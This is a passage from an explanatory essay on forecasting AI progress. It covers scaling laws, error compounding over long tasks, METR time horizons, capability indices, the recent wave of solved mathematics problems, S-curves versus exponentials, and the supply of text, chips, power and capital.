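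Developers can respond by measuring something closer to what users want. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company first tuned Copilot, its programming assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, which risked rewarding lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then also counted how many accepted characters stayed in the code. This better measure takes longer to collect, so developers often face a trade-off between fast and accurate feedback.

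### Finite memory

Any model has a finite number of possible states, so no state can beat the best of them on a fixed test. There are so many possible states that this ceiling has no practical importance. A system reaches a limit sooner when it loses old skills as fast as it gains new ones.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes learning with two probabilities, a chance w of mastering a skill and a chance u of forgetting it. In the simplest case, both stay constant. If L is the share of skills the system has mastered, each round adds w(1 − L) and removes uL. Progress stops when these are equal, at L = w/(w + u). With a 10% chance of mastering each missing skill and a 2% chance of losing each existing one, the system levels off at 83%. Doubling the chance of mastering a skill or halving the chance of forgetting one raises this to 91%.

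*ESCROW* (2026) shows this kind of loss in a company's AI agent. The researchers updated the agent four times, each time using 210 cases from 15 days of real use. Without a store of past cases, the agent's success rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7. With the store, it stayed near 0.84. The agent learned new cases about equally well with or without the store.

Storage is cheap enough to keep everything a system learns, but somebody has to keep the stored knowledge consistent. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of expert systems from an earlier period of AI, which held specialists' knowledge as written rules. The rules came to contradict one another and interact in unexpected ways, and maintaining them became expensive.

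A system that keeps learning can do better by discarding some of its old data. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts. After a year it has retrained 365 times, but its latest model is trained on only one month of data. That is sensible if old jobs are a poor guide to new ones. In *Forgetting to Improve* (2026), an algorithm worked through seven tuning problems in a row. All the methods did better when they kept data from earlier problems than when they started afresh, but the best one kept most of the data and discarded the part that hurt performance on later problems.

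### A world that keeps changing

The earlier model of flat prices moves its weight halfway to the correct value at every update. If the correct value rises by $100 per square metre between updates, the error settles at $100 just after each update and $200 just before the next. The model gets no closer than this, however long it keeps learning. If it updates twice as often, both errors halve.

Real factories show a similar pattern. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026), how often the researchers retrained their model mattered more than which past data they used. A firm that waits for a warning sign retrains late, because the predictions must get worse first. But frequent retraining costs money. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best schedule depends on that cost, the cost of mistakes and how well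 the model will perform in future. A firm may therefore choose to run a somewhat outdated model.

Experience can also hurt performance. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), AI agents learned the rules of a business system that changed three times. Agents that revised what they had already learned did better on average than agents that started again after each change, by 3.5 to 9.7 points out of 100. After the last change, however, they did worse than the agents that started again, with all three language models tested, because they kept applying a rule that no longer existed. With one model, the agent that revised its knowledge scored 79.9, compared with 90.2 for the agent that started again.

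Systems that keep learning still often outperform systems that stop. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares programs that warn when a robot is about to fail. The one that kept learning after deployment ranked failures better than a frozen version on four of five simulated test suites, though no program was best on all five.

The most useful industrial example comes from Bosch, where Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when maintenance is needed. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and new ones entered production while older ones stayed in use. The machines produced too much sensor data for Bosch to keep all of it and retrain from scratch each time. Continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model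 for each configuration.

The 40% saving is a difference between methods. It doesn't mean that maintenance costs fell by 40% over the five years, or that they would keep falling. Even a perfect prediction would not remove the cost of the repair. Continual learning let the models handle a growing range of products, which is valuable, but an economist should treat the saving as a level effect unless there is evidence that it keeps growing.

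### Limits from physics and mathematics

Physics limits computation. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 700 watts to do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. On the rough assumption that each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses over 200,000 times the minimum energy. That leaves room for about 18 doublings of efficiency, which would take some 36 years at one doubling every two years. Better algorithms could also get more out of each operation. A forecast for 2035 can therefore ignore this limit.

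Arguments that AI is limited by computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires, are weaker than they looked. A standard example is 3-SAT, the task of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method would still need exponentially many steps in the worst case, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis, and it was one of the supposed limits on what AI could do. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it, and Anthropic posted its own refutation.

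This doesn't make every large problem easy. A method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would also contradict the hypothesis, but with 1,000 variables it would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any computer. The larger question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, known as P versus NP, remains open. Even if the answer is no, that would rule out only a fast method that always works. A delivery company just needs a good route for its own vans, not a program that can find the perfect route on every map.

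Some mathematical limits are certain. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But people face the same limit, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stall at or near human ability.

### One task or an endless supply

If a task has a best possible score, "no ceiling" can only mean that the best score is a long way off. Cost savings are limited too. If a firm spends $1 million a year on translation, AI can save it at most $1 million a year on the translation it does now. Any further gain has to come from translating more or from doing something else.

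If the set of tasks is open-ended, a system's total score can grow without limit even though the score on each task is capped. Suppose a system takes up one new task every round while it keeps learning the earlier ones, and each task is worth at most one point. If it learns each task as the capped learner did, it has 1 − 1/k points from a task after k rounds on it. Its total is about 95 points after 100 rounds and about 993 after 1,000.

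That result depends on a steady supply of new tasks that are no harder and no less valuable than the old ones. If the first task takes one round and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, a system that does them in order finishes only six in 100 rounds. If each new task is worth half as much as the last, the total never reaches two points, however many tasks the system finishes.

There is little direct evidence about which of these cases is realistic. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that many tests of continual learning present tasks in an order fixed in advance. One uses internet photographs from 2004 to 2014, so the system's actions can't affect what it sees next. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), an agent worked through 600 simulated household tasks and made 159 accepted changes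 to its stored skills. Five created a new skill, one for each family of tasks, and the other 154 revised an existing one. The agent may have been able to learn more, but the test included no other kinds of task.

Mathematics comes closest to an endless supply of new tasks, because there is always another problem and a computer can check a formal proof. In most paid work, new tasks are limited by what customers want and what firms think to ask for, and it may take months to learn whether the result was any good. A forecaster who expects unlimited growth therefore needs to say where the new tasks will come from and how much they will be worth.

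## Measure whether returns are diminishing

Returns to training diminish if each equal addition of data or computing power brings a smaller gain than the one before. Whether they do depends on how the gain is measured. Returns have long been diminishing by the usual measure of a model's error. But over the same years, often with the same models, the length of the tasks that AI can finish has grown at an increasing pace.

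### What the scaling law predicts

The usual measure of error is the loss, which shows how badly a language model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln(q), and researchers average this over a large body of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as models, data or computing power grow. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

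L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. More training can reduce only these two terms, so together they are called the reducible error.

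The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its loss under the formula is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with more computing power has to divide it between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best division by finding the model size that minimizes the loss for a fixed budget. With the 2022 exponents, a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Both reducible terms then shrink by a factor of 10^(αβ/(α + β)), which is 10^0.154, or 1.42, removing about 30% of the reducible error.

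| Computing power | Weights | Training tokens | Reducible error | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 10 times | 198 billion | 4.9 trillion | 0.173 | 1.863 | 15.5% |
| 100 times | 560 billion | 17 trillion | 0.122 | 1.812 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 times | 1.6 trillion | 62 trillion | 0.085 | 1.775 | 16.9% |

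Each row uses ten times as much computing power as the one above and brings a smaller gain. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the computing power. No amount of computing power can raise the typical probability in the last column above 18.5%, because it doesn't reduce E.

The numbers from the 2022 fit are out of date and unsuitable for predicting a current model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of text and got 0.353 for both exponents, so ten times the computing power would remove a third of the reducible error. Its value for E was also higher, at about 1.87, because the floor depends on the text. The formula also extrapolates poorly. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, the predictions got worse as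 the gap in computing power widened.

The 2022 paper led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, which gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. But companies also pay each time someone uses a model, so many developers now train smaller models on far more text than the rule suggests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Better training methods can also lower the loss with the same computing power. The formula covers only pre-training, while much recent progress has come from post-training.

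### The wall that wasn't there

That last omission misled many people. In late 2024, news reports described Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as disappointed with their largest training runs, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. OpenAI's GPT-5 then used less computing power for pre-training than its predecessor. Many observers concluded that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave a better explanation in October 2025. The companies were short of chips, and they had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. If a developer stops increasing an input, the results can't show what more of it would have achieved.

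OpenAI has since published some of its own losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, measured on the company's own code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. TheZvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began falling again with GPT-5.3. Users saw large improvements during those years, and these must have come mostly from post-training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data is small.

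When the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's model began solving important open problems in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model assigned to the right token was 47%, up from 40% for GPT-4. Nobody could have predicted the newer model's abilities from those two percentages. OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss can go, but it expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as the loss approaches its minimum.

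### How small gains can lengthen tasks

Most paid work takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects one. It then completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

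| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate. A firm that couldn't use the less accurate model for a 100-step job might well use the more accurate one.

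The improvement may still take far more computing power, because the model has to eliminate nine out of ten mistakes. No known law relates mistakes per step to the loss. If mistakes per step fell in proportion to the reducible part of the loss in the Chinchilla fit, eliminating nine out of ten would take about three million times the computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power would lengthen the tasks the model can complete by only 42%.

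*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how long models can carry out a task correctly when every step is easy. Each model was given a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure meant the model had carried out a step wrongly.

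Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have lasted 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink, though the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family.

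The mistakes also weren't independent. When the researchers planted wrong totals in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and larger models had the same problem. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The researchers also looked for the longest list of words a model could add up in one go at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If mistakes were independent, these lengths would imply success rates per step of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, which would be hard to tell apart in a short test.

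In real work, an agent can do better than the formula predicts because it can check what it has done. If a model with 99% success per step caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would complete tasks of about 690 steps half the time, instead of tasks of 69 steps.

In real work, a single step that an AI can't do can also make it fail the whole task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step had carried the same small risk of failure, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all the tasks. Many of its failures seem to have come from something it couldn't do at all, so greater care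 on the other steps wouldn't have helped.

Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their task also involves adding up numbers, which a simple program could do without a mistake. Their economic argument assumes that the value of AI rises with the length of the tasks it can complete, which is plausible for a software project but less so for a long series of routine ledger entries.

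### Time horizons and capability indices

METR measures the length of real tasks by how long people take to do them. It has over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled people to do most of them so it can time them. Each AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in a few minutes.

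For models released between 2019 and March 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that in early 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The paper predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

The recent measurements are very uncertain. Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 13 times the lower, a gap equal to more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. David Rein of METR publicly warned readers to take the label "extremely noisy" literally.

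The main difficulty is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even then, METR (2026) found relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The method of analysis also matters, though less. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

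Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without this kind of reasoning have gained 6 points a year. Individual scores are fairly precise. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

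Forecasters can call the same progress "linear" or "explosive" depending on how they measure it, because a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points gained on the index. A steady gain of 14 points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or about a sevenfold annual increase in the time horizon.

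Neither trend measures returns directly, because both plot progress against time rather than spending. If companies double their spending every year and the index rises by the same 14 points, each dollar buys less progress than it did the year before. Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of spending from other causes. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's own version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears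 to explain much of the acceleration.

METR's broader estimate, which allows for problems with the index, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

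METR has also tried to measure returns to spending on a single problem, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models work on an already highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that AI was more cost-effective than people only for budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. These results show diminishing returns, although the estimates are rough, come from one contest and predate the current models.

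### Open problems in mathematics

The most dramatic numbers come from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain open a century after somebody proposes them. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 of 100 problems in six months. The two lists contain different problems and AI Impacts warns of bias in its sample, but no plausible correction would close a roughly ninetyfold gap.

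This doesn't mean that AI became ninety times as capable, because a modest improvement can bring many problems within reach at once if they lie just beyond what a model can do. In October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to 372 long-standing problems. According to TheZvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given about 4,000 such problems to a single model, mostly with one standard prompt. The success rate was about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* points out that OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model had failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell how far beyond the model's reach they were.

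The count can't keep rising for long either, because another 32 every six months would use up the remaining 68 problems in about 13 months. If the rate drops before then, it may be because the easier problems have already been solved, even if the models are still improving.

### Tests that mislead in both directions

Once a test with a maximum score becomes too easy, progress appears to stop. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed for top experts. Someone who followed only the school-level tests would have seen scores flatten just as models were starting to solve research-level problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing tests across the field and that doubts about the tests' reliability are growing.

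Tests can also make AI look better than it is at ordinary work, because developers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark trend projected tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using people who are new to each project, and an expert who knew the project might be up to ten times as fast. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Forecasters of output should still give the company data more weight than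 the benchmark, because the data come from work that people wanted done.

An average score also hides how uneven AI's skills are. In July 2026, a few months before the wave of mathematical results, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated after 2024 on several measures of ability, but cautions that it may have accelerated less where answers are hard to check. A forecast for law or nursing therefore needs a test from that field. If none exists, the forecaster should widen the forecast's range instead of applying the trend from programming.

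### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

An S-curve starts out almost like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, whose growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the data.

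The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every year with two logistic curves that start at the same level and, at first, grow at nearly the same rate.

| Years | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

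After five years, the three curves differ by at most 3%. After eight, the lower S-curve is 20% below the exponential. METR lowered some recent horizons by at least that much when it corrected a single mistake. A confidence interval spanning a factor of 13 is too wide to distinguish curves this close together. By year 15, however, the exponential is more than 30 times as high as the lower S-curve.

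METR prefers an exponential for its data because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That is reasonable for describing the past, but a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit just as well. METR's stronger reason for not fitting a logistic curve is that small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

An exponential trend that fits the data well still rules out some low ceilings. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen by 10% when the level reaches a tenth of the ceiling. A forecaster who could detect that slowdown, and saw none, could conclude that the ceiling was at least ten times the current level. If it is exactly ten times, and the time horizon has been growing tenfold a year, extending the exponential would overestimate the horizon by a factor of about 2 after one year and about 11 after two.

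Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of predicting the end of progress when one curve flattens. OpenAI's pre-training loss stalled for almost three years while reasoning models pushed Epoch's index up faster than before. A series of S-curves, each from a new method, can look like a single exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. A forecaster can't tell from the combined curve whether another method will arrive.

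A curve that fits past data can still forecast badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster published an equation in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. LaC News24's *I corpi stanchi del Duemilaventisei* (2026) attributes his error to biology rather than mathematics, because people began having fewer children. Demographers could have learned about that change by studying families, but not by fitting the old population figures more closely. For AI, the equivalent is to study what each further improvement requires, starting with data, chips and money.

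## Check the supply of data, computing power and money

A developer can improve a model with more data, more computing power or better methods, all of which cost money. The supplies of these inputs grow at very different speeds. A shortage of one slows progress only if the others can't make up for it.

| Input | Present supply | Recent growth | Likely limit | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public human text | Worth about 400 trillion tokens, allowing for repeated use | 0–10% a year | How much people write | Repetition, synthetic text, checkable tasks |
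| AI chips | Equal to over 15 million H100s at the start of 2026 | About 2.6-fold a year | Memory, packaging, electricity | Better algorithms |
| Electricity for AI | Tens of gigawatts | Roughly doubling each year at the largest sites | Power plants and grid connections | More efficient chips |
| Capital spending | Nearly $1 trillion a year | About 1.7-fold a year for chips | Cash flow and investors' patience | Cheaper computing |
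| Algorithms | No fixed stock | 2.5-fold to sixfold a year | Unknown | More computing power |

### Human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known forecast of a data shortage in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They first expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. In the revision, they also counted filtered web pages, because models trained on them can do as well as models trained on hand-picked sources. Their median date for running out is now 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

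The method compares the supply of text with the size of the largest training sets. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of text each, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on, but a developer can use it several times. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

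The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 400 trillion after 4.2 years, in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues average this trend with a projection based on computing power. The date comes about a year earlier if developers keep training smaller models on extra text.

The early end of the range now looks unlikely. The forecast assumed that text would run out when training runs reached about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, a five-hundredth of that. The forecast's formula for the most efficient amount of text is D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of tokens and C is the number of operations. It gives about 18 trillion tokens for 10²⁶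 operations. For Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at 5 × 10²⁶, it gives 41 trillion, a tenth of the supply. These figures are rough because companies rarely publish the real ones and many use more text than the formula suggests. But a developer now at 10²⁶ who increased computing power fivefold every year would not reach 5 × 10²⁸ until late 2030.

High-quality text may run short much sooner than text in general. Silver and Sutton's complaint was about material that can still teach a strong system something, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of it there is.

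Social media holds around a quadrillion tokens of private text, and messaging apps hold about as much, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and the text is split among competing companies. Paying people to write more is hardly practical for general training. Ten million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

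### Repeated and synthetic text

Repetition works well at first. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* measured how much a model gains from seeing the same text again. In its fit, a collection of U tokens that the model sees once and then r more times is worth about

U × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−r/15))]

tokens of fresh text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, ten passes are worth 7.8 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues allow for at most a fivefold gain, because the later passes use a lot of computing power for little benefit.

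Synthetic text, which models write themselves, is plentiful. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on it may learn nothing useful, or even get worse.

Shumailov and colleagues described the worst case, called model collapse, in 2023. When each new model trains only on the output of the previous one, rare material disappears. Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection mention a rare disease, and a model trained on it writes 100 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those 100 texts would have no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither would any later model.

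Errors also build up when models learn from other models' output. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so its estimate is typically off by 1 cm. It then generates 100 heights around that estimate, with the same spread, and the next model learns only from those. This adds a new error of about 1 cm, and so does each later repetition. The errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the hundredth model in the chain is typically off by √100 = 10 cm.

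The main reply, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, is that developers keep their old data. If each model trains on the real people and on everyone invented so far, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. The squared error of the nth model is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error stays below 1.3 cm.

This convincingly answers the fear that AI-written text on the web will ruin future models, provided that developers keep enough human text in the mix. It is a much weaker argument for endless improvement. The error also never falls below the original 1 cm, because the invented people add no new information about real heights. Synthetic text can still be useful if it presents known facts in a form that is easier to learn from, but a system needs some outside check on what it produces to go beyond the human data.

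### Tasks with checkable answers

A computer can check a proof, run a program or decide who won a game. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. In 100 attempts it has a 99.4% chance of at least one correct answer, and a perfect checker will find it. Training on the correct answers then teaches the model to solve the problem reliably.

Training a model on its own checked answers works only if the model sometimes succeeds and the checker is good. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of solving it in 100, so it usually has nothing to learn from. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers, a model that is right 5% of the time will produce almost as many wrong answers that pass the check as right answers. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data promising in mathematics, programming and games, but doubted that it would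 work as well where answers are harder to check.

Since then, this kind of training has produced large gains without better pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite having the better pre-training loss. The companies tested the models under different settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 equals almost a year of progress at the recent pace.

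Experts write many of the tasks used in this training, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on these experts, who also write model answers and marking schemes. In December 2025 Patel argued that this spending is a sign of weak learning, because a new employee can learn a firm's software on the job without a purpose-built course of thousands of marked exercises.

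Patel has a point, but paying experts to prepare tasks would make sense even for an AI that learns fairly well. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 20 hours to prepare a task, 100,000 tasks cost $200 million. Spread over 100 million users, that is $2 each, and no user has to wait while the system learns. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that only one firm needs, because that firm would pay the whole bill. Forecasters should therefore expect AI to improve more slowly in work with few customers to share the cost.

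### Chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. That is down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Some signs suggest a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Quarterly sales can jump when a new chip arrives. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

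Part of the growth comes from better chips and part from more money. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 cost about $60 billion. Combining these figures with its older sales data suggests that those chips delivered about 2.1 times as much computing per dollar as the chips sold at the start of 2024, a gain of roughly 50% a year. The 2.5-fold annual growth therefore combines about a 1.5-fold increase in computing per dollar with a 1.7-fold increase in spending. If spending stopped rising, buyers would still get more computing power each year for the same money.

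AI chip sales add to a stock, so the total supply can keep growing quickly even after sales slow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. In the year to mid-2026, the stock grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to this work. Economists should give more weight to the growth in agent capacity when forecasting how much work AI will do, and use the growth in the chip stock when forecasting the size of training runs.

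Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage of computing power if current demand trends continue, especially for agents that work through long documents or long series of steps. Prices for the best models would rise, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. Those users might not lose much, because small models soon match what the best models could do earlier.

The leading AI companies' computing power has so far grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Other organizations still have much of the world's AI computing power, so OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. Suppose a group of companies has a quarter of the total, and its computing power grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold. The group would have all of it after about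 3.2 years, and could then grow only as fast as the total. The same arithmetic applies to training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Shortages of particular inputs can also limit chip production. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together. Manufacturers can expand both, but a new plant takes years to build, so more spending doesn't immediately produce more chips.

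### Electricity and capital

AI computing uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the demand of New York state. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their power needs and hardware costs had doubled every year. If these trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost about $200 billion.

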